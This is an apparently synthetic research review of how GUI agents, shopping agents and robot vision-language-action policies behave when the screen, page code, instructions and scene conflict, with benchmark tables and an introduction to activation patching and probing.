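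Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19% of the ghosts as visible, although it was one of the models that followed the code most on web text. How much a model relies on code seems to depend on what it has to find out from the screen.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues then tested clicks in AndroidWorld, which runs phone apps in an emulator, and MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and coordinates. It had to click the element with a given label by answering with a number from the list.

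Suppose "Save" is number 3 and "Cancel" is number 5. In the conflict condition, the list attaches the word "Save" to number 5, but the screenshot and coordinates stay the same. The right answer is still 3, because "Save" still appears there on the screen. Three open models chose the number that the list paired with the requested text on 80 to 100% of the items. They were wrong on 91 to 100% of the items, compared with at most 5% when the list was accurate. The team could check 36 phone cases by carrying out the click, and 25 of those clicks opened the wrong page.

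An agent could make these errors even if it read the screen perfectly. To choose number 3, it has to find "Save" in the image, match its location to the coordinates in the list, and select an entry whose text reads "Cancel".

The team's own results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this happens. Across 120 conflicts, the model clicked the wrong element on 65% of the items where it had reported the code's value and on 26% of those where it had reported the screen's. The team takes this as evidence that wrong actions come from wrong beliefs. But on every other item, GPT-5.4 answered that it couldn't find the element. It never clicked the right one, even on the 54 items where it had correctly reported the screen's value.

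The form of the answer matters a great deal. The team varied it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the phone screens.

| The agent answers with | Follows the code in conflict | Wrong without conflict | Wrong in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 43% | 50% |
| An element ID | 64% | 12% | 84% |
| A list number | 90% | 4% | 95% |
| A text label | 98% | 2% | 100% |

The result for text labels is almost inevitable, because an agent that sees "Save" on the screen and answers "Save" selects whichever entry in the list has that text. Answering with coordinates avoids the list's text, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B wasn't good at producing them. UGround and Aguvis, two agents trained to answer with coordinates, followed the code on only 2 to 7% of items. On the web tasks, their error rates under conflict (5% and 11%) were about the same as without conflict.

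Having agents answer with coordinates doesn't help when the page's code lists an element that the screen doesn't show. When asked to click such an element and answer with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked the element's listed position 84% of the time, and OS-Atlas-7B did so every time. The right response is to click nothing, so this test partly measures whether an agent will refrain from clicking.

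A single wrong click can ruin a longer task. Each model attempted 62 browser tasks with an accurate list throughout, then repeated them with the conflict only in the first step. Success fell from 77–86% to 21–29%. After a wrong first click caused by the list, agents recovered in 41–63% of the tasks that normally took one step, but in at most 3% of those that normally took two or more, even though every later screenshot and list was accurate.

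The tasks may partly explain this low recovery rate. In almost half of them, the agent had to click buttons in a given order, and a wrong first click may be impossible to undo. The tasks were also no longer than six clicks. A test in which every wrong step could be undone would show more clearly whether agents notice their mistakes.

### Comparing remedies

The team compared three remedies on the same click tasks. The first was a prompt telling the model to trust the pixels over the list. The second cropped the chosen element from the screenshot, asked the model whether the crop showed the requested label, and refused to act if it didn't. The third made the same check but, if it failed, searched the other elements on the screen for one that showed the label. The table gives the ranges for four open models on the browser tasks, counting refusals as failures.

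| Remedy | Follows the code | Fails to click the right element |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Check, then refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Check, then search | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The prompt hardly changed anything, although a similar prompt had almost fixed GPT-5.4's answers to questions. An agent can know that the screen is right and still not know which list number belongs to the button it sees.

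Zhang and colleagues favor checking and searching because only this remedy reduced both kinds of error. It still failed on more than half of the browser tasks and 68 to 94% of the phone tasks, and it required about two extra model queries per click in the browser and three to six on the phone. Refusing may be better when a wrong click has serious consequences, as with a payment, but the check also rejected correct clicks. This raised the error rate on tasks without any conflict to between 6 and 10% in the browser and as much as 48% on the phone.

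UGround and Aguvis did better on the browser conflicts than any agent with a remedy. For agents that can click accurately by coordinates, changing the output format therefore looks more promising than adding checks, except when the code lists things that aren't on the screen.

### Auditing what a shopping agent cares about

A shopping agent's task often has no correct answer. If one product is cheaper and another has better reviews, the agent's choice shows whether price or reviews influenced it more. These conflicts are between product features rather than between the screen and the code, but the same approach can measure each feature's influence.

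In 2025, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Randomizing matters because good products on a real site tend to earn both badges and top positions, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

The team then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score:

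score = position effect + badge effects + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The probability that the agent picks a product is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the products on the page. The difference between two products' scores is the log-odds of picking one over the other, so this is an additive model like the one for images and text. The product effect covers everything that stays fixed, such as the brand.

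For Claude Sonnet 4, an "overall pick" badge from the platform adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. If a product has a 10% chance, the badge raises its odds from 1:9 to 2.9:9, or a 24% chance. The table shows how each change affects a 10% chance, with the last two rows calculated from the fitted effects.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
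| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models sensibly prefer cheap, well-rated products and count advertising against a product, but their response to position is harder to justify. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Position effects also appeared when the agents received a text list instead of a screenshot, so they don't come only from how the models process images. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these effects.

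A later version of the study adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Besbes and colleagues again found that position effects differ between models, and that agents are less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag and more likely to choose one the platform promotes. Model updates also changed which products the agents bought, sometimes drastically, so the results of an audit of one version may not hold for the next.

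### When choice rates hide the size of an effect

A choice rate can't show how strong a very strong cue is. If a cue shifts the log-odds between two equal products by 4, the agent chooses the product with the cue 98% of the time. If it shifts them by 8, the rate is 99.97%. The second cue is twice as strong, but a test with a few hundred trials would hardly distinguish them.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure a cue's strength by the price increase needed to cancel it. They show an agent two matched products, add a sentence such as an endorsement to one, and raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. In six of their conditions, the agent chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increases that canceled these cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

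This measure depends on how strongly price affects the agent's choices. If the effect is small, even a weak cue will seem to be worth a lot of money. Buecheler and colleagues therefore measure each model's price sensitivity with no cue present and advise against ranking models by the price increase alone.

They also point out that a rate of 50% can be misleading. An agent that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time if the experimenter balances the order, so it will look indifferent between the products when it has actually ignored them. The same could happen in any conflict test that reports only an average over both orders.

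*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested newer models and separated the effect of a product's position from the effect of the letter labeling it. The researchers made pictures of shelves with 12 products labeled A to L, and moved the products and letters independently. Being labeled A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna, relative to an average letter. All three models also preferred the top shelf to the bottom one, by 0.66 to 1.18 in log-odds, compared with 0.11 for people. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 preferred the shelf that was now at the top of the image.

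These effects matter mostly when the agent has no clear goal. When the prompt described a need that only one product met, the models chose that product on 90 to 96% of shelves. The models could find a product by its price on nearly every shelf, but price had no clear effect on their choices until the prompt described a shopper on a budget. The results of a shopping audit therefore depend on the agent's instructions as well as the agent itself.

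### When the agent has to look for the evidence

In these tests, the agent receives both sides of the conflict at once, but in longer computer tasks it may have to find the contrary evidence itself. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 tasks in which agents working together give conflicting information. For example, another agent might report from old data that a new version of a website is working, while a dashboard shows that it is failing. The instructions mention the contradiction, but the agent has to inspect the evidence, which includes image files, to work out which side is right and then carry out the right steps.

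GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 about 25%, the two highest rates among 15 models. A model passes a task only if every check succeeds, and these two satisfied about two thirds of the individual checks. Lai and colleagues report that weaker models tended to follow the misleading messages, while stronger ones looked at the images and cited the right evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's lead may partly reflect a longer step limit, since it took 26.1 steps on average and the standard limit was 20. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate from 12.8% to 29.2%, but Claude Opus 5 gained less than two points from extra steps.

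Without the images, the models kept only 11 to 13% of their usual pass rate, even on tasks that didn't explicitly require an image. So the models needed and used information in the images. That information wasn't necessarily visual, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can't process images, passed 19.8% of the tasks when given transcripts of the images' text, about as many as several models that saw the originals.

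Lai and colleagues also found that models passed 28.1% of tasks that only required investigating a conflict, but 11.0% of tasks that required fixing it. A control comparison showed almost no difference. They conclude that resolving a conflict is much harder than detecting it. But fixing a problem adds steps, and one failed step fails the task. The average share of checks passed fell by only about eight points, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a shared file, and these failures have little to do with whether the models relied on the right source.

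### When the agent should stop

Sometimes the instruction itself conflicts with the screen. If a user asks an agent to click the red button and every button is blue, the agent should stop and report the problem. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CONFLICT-GUI, created by changing instructions from existing phone datasets. It has 2,364 ordinary instructions, 1,174 that conflict with the screen, and 1,122 that contradict themselves, such as an instruction to save a file by clicking the delete button.

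The table shows how often some of the models carried out ordinary instructions correctly, and how often they stopped when the instruction conflicted with the screen. The last column shows the effect of prompting the models to check, before acting, that the instruction makes sense and fits the screen.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Stops, usual prompt | Stops, prompt to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
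| GPT-5 | 76% | 1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77% | 7% | 37% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 78% | 5% | 24% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 did just as well on ordinary instructions when given the added prompt, so the prompt didn't simply make it more likely to stop. It could already detect many of the conflicts but didn't act on them unless the prompt asked it to check. Huang and colleagues also found agents that mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

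The scoring is somewhat strict because only stopping and reporting the conflict counts as success. An agent that scrolls down to look for a red button fails, even though scrolling can be a reasonable next step. With the usual prompt, GPT-5 took the type of action the original instruction called for in 74% of the screen conflicts. Some of its other responses may have been attempts to look further.

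The researchers also tried changing the models' internal activity. When that activity is similar enough to the pattern typical of conflicts, their method adds a pattern that makes stopping more likely. With both this method and the prompt to check, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in 71% of screen conflicts, and its score on ordinary instructions fell by only one point. The benefit was smaller when a conflict appeared only after several steps. In 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 2% of the time with the usual prompt, 12% with the prompt to check, and 36% with both.

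## Robot policies: the instruction against the scene

If every training video of a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a robot policy can learn to open cabinets on sight. It will then do well on a test with similar scenes even if the instruction has no effect on its movements.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations with the instructions removed and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that had instructions.

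They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each.

| LIBERO suite | What identifies the task | Success with instructions | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | The objects around the target, or the instruction | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | The starting positions, or the instruction | 97.8% | 90.2% |
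| Long | The scene, or the instruction | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | Only the instruction | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal start from the same scene, so a policy without instructions can do little better than pick one task and succeed a tenth of the time.

Lian and colleagues explain this with conditional entropy. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. The information that actions and instructions share, beyond what the scene already provides, is

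I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, the entropy of the instruction given the scene, H(ℓ | v), is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, both H(ℓ | v) and the shared information are zero. A policy that reads the instruction then fits the demonstrations as well as one that doesn't, so something else has to determine which one the training produces. Lian and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the policy can't learn to depend on the instruction in this case.

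The experiment also shows only that a policy can succeed without instructions if it was trained without them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead removed the instruction from three policies that had been trained with one. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98.2% of the time, but π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 56.6% and π0 from 98.8% to 26.8%. These last two policies had come to depend on the instruction, even though the scene alone would have been enough.

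### Naming another task in the same scene

To find out which input a policy follows, the experimenter can keep the scene, name a different task that is possible there, and record which task the robot carries out. Keeping the scene fixed is essential. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when each was paired with its usual image. When the image came from another moment in the same scene, one measure of the separation between the movements fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so much of the difference that seemed to come from the instructions had come from the images.

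Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks. Some tasks name an object that was only part of the background in training, and others name an object absent from the fine-tuning data. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object and whether the robot completes the named task, and it records the same for the task the policy learned in that scene.

| Policy | Touches named object | Touches trained object | Completes named task | Completes trained task |
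| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column makes this a conflict test because it shows that π0.5 carried out a different task from start to finish in most of the trials on unfamiliar tasks. The 13.2% success rate alone could have meant that the model lacked the skill.

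A further test shows that skill still matters. Fang and colleagues removed the trained object from some of the scenes, which made the familiar task impossible. Average success at the named task across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robot away from tasks it could do. But the policies still failed 60% of the time with that object gone, and its presence can't explain those failures.

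The team's remedy is called Counterfactual Action Guidance. It computes one action with the instruction (a₁) and one without it (a₀), then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right, and ω multiplies that shift. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 6 cm and the gripper moves 4 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the shift becomes 12 cm and the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with a blank prompt or from a second policy trained on images alone. Using the second policy worked better.

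The method raised the second policy's completion rate on the named task from 13.2% to 21.7%, and lowered its rate on the trained task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The drop for this policy, π0.5, was almost three times the gain, so most of the wrong completions that the method prevented seem to have become failures at both tasks. That is an improvement if the wrong action is dangerous, but the policy still usually failed to do the named task. The method amplifies the instruction's effect on the movement, so it helps little when that effect is small. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed at 0% when the instruction named a different object in a familiar layout.

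Adding one or two demonstrations per task helped at least as much as the guidance. On a physical arm, the team fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each of the others. Across four of the less-trained tasks, the model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Adding the guidance raised these counts to 8, 20 and 30.

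### Obedient in one suite and not in another

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the paper with the ruler experiment, Xie and Alanwar ran a similar test on three of the original LIBERO suites. The swapped instructions all came from the training set, so the policy had learned every named task in some scene. The simulator checked every task's completion conditions and recorded the first task the robot completed. Xie and Alanwar also degraded the instructions in steps, from the original sentence down to gibberish and an empty string.

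OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes on LIBERO-Goal. When 30% of the instruction's words were deleted, the rate was 67%. With gibberish or no instruction, it was 10 to 13%, because the policy then always carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, which was sometimes the instructed one.

On LIBERO-Object, the same architecture completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of swapped episodes and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%, even though the named object was always in view. These policies were trained separately, but a single policy trained on all four suites gave nearly the same result, following 98% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object. So whether a policy follows language can depend entirely on the scene.

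No swaps came from LIBERO-Spatial, because its ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where objects start. With unreadable instructions, the policy trained on that suite succeeded 61 to 64% of the time on average, succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others.

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene in training, so the scene doesn't favor any of them, and a swapped instruction is just another familiar request. The 97% on LIBERO-Goal therefore doesn't show that the instruction overcame the scene, because the two hardly conflict. The LIBERO-Object swaps do create a conflict, since each layout had always come with one task.

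The second policy, π0.5, behaved almost identically on LIBERO-Goal, also with 97%. On LIBERO-Object it split three ways:

| Outcome on LIBERO-Object with a swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Completes the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Completes neither | 0–3% | 42% |

The conflict often stopped π0.5 from doing anything useful. A score that left out the "neither" row, as the shape-bias formula does, would hide these failures. It would give π0.5 a following rate of 48% for the instruction and make it look evenly balanced. Xie and Alanwar interpret the failures as a sign that the policy still gives weight to a redundant instruction. The completion records don't show what happened in the failed episodes. The robot may have hesitated, moved between the two objects, or reached for the place where the named object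 had stood in another scene. Mixing two responses can make a robot fail at both tasks, for example by closing its gripper between the objects, whereas mixing two answers to a color question produces an odd answer at worst.

### The tag that the policy did not learn

Across the three suites, policies depended more on the instruction when it provided more information beyond what the scene showed. This is only a correlation, and the suites differ in other ways, so Xie and Alanwar tried to make the instruction redundant themselves. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Goal with a small colored square painted in the corner of every main-camera image. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the image identified the task, as the layout does in LIBERO-Object. They trained a second model on the same images without the square.

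The model with the tag still followed instructions, although it should have started to ignore them if redundancy in the training data alone determined the weights. When the tag indicated one task and the instruction named another, the model carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the model without tags. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the tagged task only 7 to 8% of the time, though the tag had identified the task in every training image.

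Xie and Alanwar attribute this to competition between the inputs. The base model had already learned to use instructions, so it quickly learned to predict the demonstrated actions from the instruction, which left little error for the tag to reduce. They suggest that the policy relies on the layout in LIBERO-Object because the vision encoder already represents it well. On this account, the training statistics determine whether a policy needs a cue, but when either of two cues is sufficient, the policy relies on the one that the model could already use or represent better before training.

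The explanation is plausible, but nobody trained a model with the tag and a blank instruction, so we don't know whether this kind of fine-tuning could have taught the model to use the tag at all. It may not have, because the square covered only about 1.6% of the image, random cropping sometimes trimmed it, and the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters. The case for competition would be much stronger if a model with blank instructions had learned all ten tasks from the tag.

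LIBERO-Object is better evidence that the statistics of the fine-tuning data don't by themselves determine which input a policy acts on. The layout predicts the task for both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, yet one ignores the instruction and the other acts on it about as often as it acts on the layout. The two models differ in architecture, earlier training and fine-tuning method, and any of these could explain the difference in behavior.

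### Recalling a familiar task

A policy can respond to the words of an instruction without acting on their meaning. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed instructions or scenes in ways that usually called for a new action, such as putting a plate on a cabinet after training with a bowl. An annotator watched 381 attempts by the policy π0.5 and compared each with the tasks from its training. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts, carried out a different training task in 15%, and did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%. Another 4% of attempts were incoherent.

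The 15% matter because a policy that ignored the instruction would have no reason to switch tasks when the wording changed. Most of the switches were on LIBERO-Goal. In 22 of 45 of them, π0.5 carried out the task whose training instruction was worded most like the new one. With ten tasks to choose from, chance would give four or five. So the instruction does affect the choice, but π0.5 seems to choose partly by matching the new instruction to the most similar one from training.

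This limits what we can conclude from the 97% success rate on LIBERO-Goal. The instructions in that test were all in the training set. When Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions in the same suite, its success rate was 21%. The two studies used different versions of π0.5, but both versions do well on familiar instructions, so the difference between them is unlikely to explain a 76-point gap.

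Chen and colleagues also tested the scene's influence by swapping the positions of two objects while keeping the instruction the same. In 25 of 30 attempts, π0.5 went to the named object's old position and picked up the wrong object. In nine more attempts, they also moved that wrong object by 10 cm, and the robot followed it every time. The robot was using the camera to guide its hand, but not to check that it had the right object.

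Their remedy is to train on demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, so the instruction alone doesn't determine the movement. On a physical arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. The scenes must look different enough for the policy to tell them apart. In an early attempt, the team mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

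The paper also reports an error in a widely used benchmark, LIBERO-PRO. For tests with changed instructions, the released code took the instruction from the file name, which still contained the old one. The policy therefore received the original request, while the simulator scored it on the new task. A robot that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed nearly every trial and appeared to ignore language. With the error fixed, π0.5 scores between 11% and 53% on these tests, depending on the suite, and these poor results now reflect the policy rather than the error. Any conflict test needs a check that the edited input reaches the model. Chen and colleagues used a scripted robot that reads the delivered instruction, and it completed 90 of 100 tasks on the suite where π0.5 scored 11%.

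### Empty and wrong prompts

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five VLAs with empty prompts and some of the five with wrong prompts as well. The table shows how often a policy still completed the scene's original task.

| Policy | Suite | Correct prompt | Empty prompt | Wrong object named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-VLA | Object | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
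| X-VLA | Goal | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89% | 0% | not tested |

X-VLA did at least as well on LIBERO-Object when the prompt named a wrong object as when there was no prompt, so the presence of an instruction may affect its performance more than the instruction's content. π0.5 seemed to behave similarly, doing the task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was instructed not to.

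Grant and colleagues conclude that policies use language only when the scene leaves the task unclear. SmolVLA is a clear exception, since it failed all 500 episodes without a prompt on a suite where the scene identifies the task. It also failed with one-word and irrelevant prompts. Their evidence that π0.5 doesn't use the object's name to decide where to go is also weak. They changed the name and found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up, but every task in LIBERO-Object ends at the same basket, so the gripper would end up in much the same place whichever object it had picked up. Xie and Alanwar recorded which task the robot completed and found that π0.5 fetched the named object 28% of the time.

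The studies by Grant, Fang, and Xie and Alanwar all measured success without a usable instruction, but their figures for the same policies differ. The last column covers gibberish prompts as well as empty ones.

| Policy and suite | Grant and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Xie and Alanwar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, Object | 32% | 57% | 62–72% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 55% | 68% | 76–79% |
| π0.5, Goal | 6% | 10% | 7–12% |
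| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 96% | 98% | 97–100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 58% | 83% | 61–64% or 82–86% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 12% | 10% | 10–13% |

The prompt is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since all three studies included an empty one. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, the cause is probably the checkpoint (a trained version of the model). Xie and Alanwar got 61 to 64% from the checkpoint trained on that suite alone and 82 to 86% from the one trained on all four suites. The other two studies' figures are each close to one of these ranges.

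For π0.5, the cause is less clear. Xie and Alanwar used a public fine-tuned checkpoint and five starting layouts per task. Grant and colleagues repeated a single layout 50 times per task, so their 500 episodes on each suite cover only ten layouts, and one unlucky layout can lower the average by up to ten points. Their π0.5 also succeeded less often with correct prompts, at 91% on LIBERO-Object compared with 98% in Fang's study. Either the layouts or the checkpoint could explain the gap, and no study changed just one of them. The safest conclusion, which all three studies support, is that without an instruction π0.5 loses some of its ability on LIBERO-Object and nearly all of it on LIBERO-Goal.

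These are also policies fine-tuned on a few narrow simulated suites. Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, has since trained π0.7 on more varied data, but none of these studies tested that model.

### Information that a network has but does not use

When a policy carries out the same task regardless of the prompt, information from the prompt may have been lost early in the network, or it may be present but have no effect on the policy's actions. Grant and colleagues used linear probes to look for this information. A probe takes the list of numbers h that represents the network's activity at some layer and computes a score w·h + b for each possible label. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labeled examples. If the correct label usually gets the highest score on new examples, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form.

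A probe on the late layers of every VLA tested identified the type of prompt (such as correct, empty, negated or wrong-object) with over 99% accuracy. This information had evidently reached those layers even in policies whose behavior hardly changed with the prompt.

A probe can read the prompt from a layer's activity even when the prompt has no effect on the robot's movement. Suppose the layer's activity consists of two numbers, h = (s, p), where s depends on the scene and p on the prompt, and the rest of the network computes the movement as 1·s + 0·p. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers p exactly, but changing p doesn't change the movement. Researchers choose the probe's weights to make the information readable, and the network may have no corresponding weights. Similarly, a probe could read a speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's activity, but the model's answers followed a false text.

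The probe could also be accurate without detecting meaning, because an empty prompt differs from a full sentence in many ways unrelated to meaning, and so does a sentence that begins with "do not". Its accuracy therefore can't show that the policy's grounding, its link between words and things in the scene, is intact, though Grant and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A probe that tested grounding would have to predict something like the location of the named object in scenes that contain several candidates.

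To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change that information and watch the behavior. Grant and colleagues did this with π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, the robot completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a fixed pattern to the network's activity, calculated from the difference between the true instruction and the filler. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the true instruction. A random pattern of the same size produced 6 successes, and a pattern from another task produced 2. So π0.5 uses information about the instruction in a scene where several tasks are possible. But the filler gave no competing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how π0.5 would resolve a conflict.

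The size of a change in a policy's internal activity is also a poor guide to its effect on movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how much each alteration changed the internal activity and the predicted movement. Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more to a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left", but comparatively little to the name of an object that wasn't there. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had one of the largest effects on the movement but left the overall pattern of activity almost the same. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the predicted movement with the one in the original demonstration, so a large effect means that the word mattered, but not that the robot would have followed the reversed direction.

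## Where in the network a conflict is settled

Suppose a vision-language model gets a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and answers "cat" when asked what is in the image. It may have failed to extract "dog" from the photo, even if it can do so when the photo comes alone. Or it may have extracted "dog" but followed the caption anyway. Both cases produce the same answer and the same following rate, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

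Each layer of these networks has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms the activity at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position. After the last layer, the total at the final position determines the next word.

### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching copies part of this activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. The example below applies it to the dog photo, with invented numbers for the log-odds of "dog" against "cat".

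1. Run the model on the photo with the caption "A photo of a dog", and save the activity of every part. The log-odds are +5.
2. Run it with the same photo and question, but the caption "A photo of a cat". The log-odds are −1, so the model answers "cat".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one attention head's output with the output saved from the first. The later layers respond to the replacement, and the log-odds rise to +2. The model now answers "dog".

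The head's effect is a share of the difference between the two ordinary runs:

restoration = (patched − conflict) / (agreement − conflict) = (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)) = 0.5

A head scores 0 if it has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the first run's log-odds. Researchers repeat this for every head or layer over many items. They often also report the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's top answer changes.

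The test finds parts of the network that respond to whatever differs between the runs. Only the caption differed here, so the head's output must depend on the caption. Changing the photo instead would have revealed parts that respond to the image, and changing the question would have revealed parts that respond to what the user asked for.

Some patches are bound to work. Copying the final layer's activity at the last position always restores the other run's answer, because the answer depends only on that activity. Copying every position at one layer does too, because the later layers then receive nothing from the original run. Other patches are bound to fail, such as those Gao and colleagues applied to a recording that came before the conflicting text.

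In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs questions with a false premise, such as one about an object missing from the photo. They then patched in each attention head's output from a run with a neutral question. Some heads pushed the answer toward the premise and others pushed against it, mostly in the middle and later layers.

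The team then silenced the heads that pushed toward the premase while the models wrote their answers. The share of items on which the model accepted the premise fell from 44% to 22% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 29% to 23% for Qwen2.5-VL. Silencing the heads that pushed against the premise raised the rate, while silencing the same number of random heads hardly changed it. The random heads came from the whole network. Drawing them from the same layers as the targeted heads would have been a stricter control.

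Silencing a part shows whether the model depends on it, whereas patching shows only that the part can change the answer.

### Is the losing input still there?

Hua and colleagues gave four VLMs mismatched photos and captions and asked them to report either the image or the caption. The models differed in which source interfered more with their answers. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than about the image. Qwen2.5-VL reported the image correctly on 92% of items from Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but on only 35% from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. Images this small may be weaker evidence.

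The team trained linear probes to recover the image's label and the caption's label from the network's activity when the two conflicted. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. A third probe detected whether the image and caption agreed, and its accuracy peaked in a later layer. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) also reports a detectable sign of conflict in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision.

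Information from the losing input was therefore still present in the network, at least on these photographs. But a probe can recover information that the network never uses, so Hua and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that influence the choice. They grouped the activity into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the image labels or the caption labels. In the last layer, the better the clusters matched the requested source, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94. But the last layer is one step from the answer, so how well its clusters match the requested source is nearly the same measurement as accuracy.

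In a more direct test, they scaled the output of one head at a time, at the last position, by factors from −10 to 10 and found two useful types of head in Qwen2.5-VL. A promotion head favors one source regardless of the question, and a router head favors whichever source the question asks for. The table shows the model's accuracy with one head's output multiplied by ten.

| Question about | Dataset | Unchanged | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
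| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
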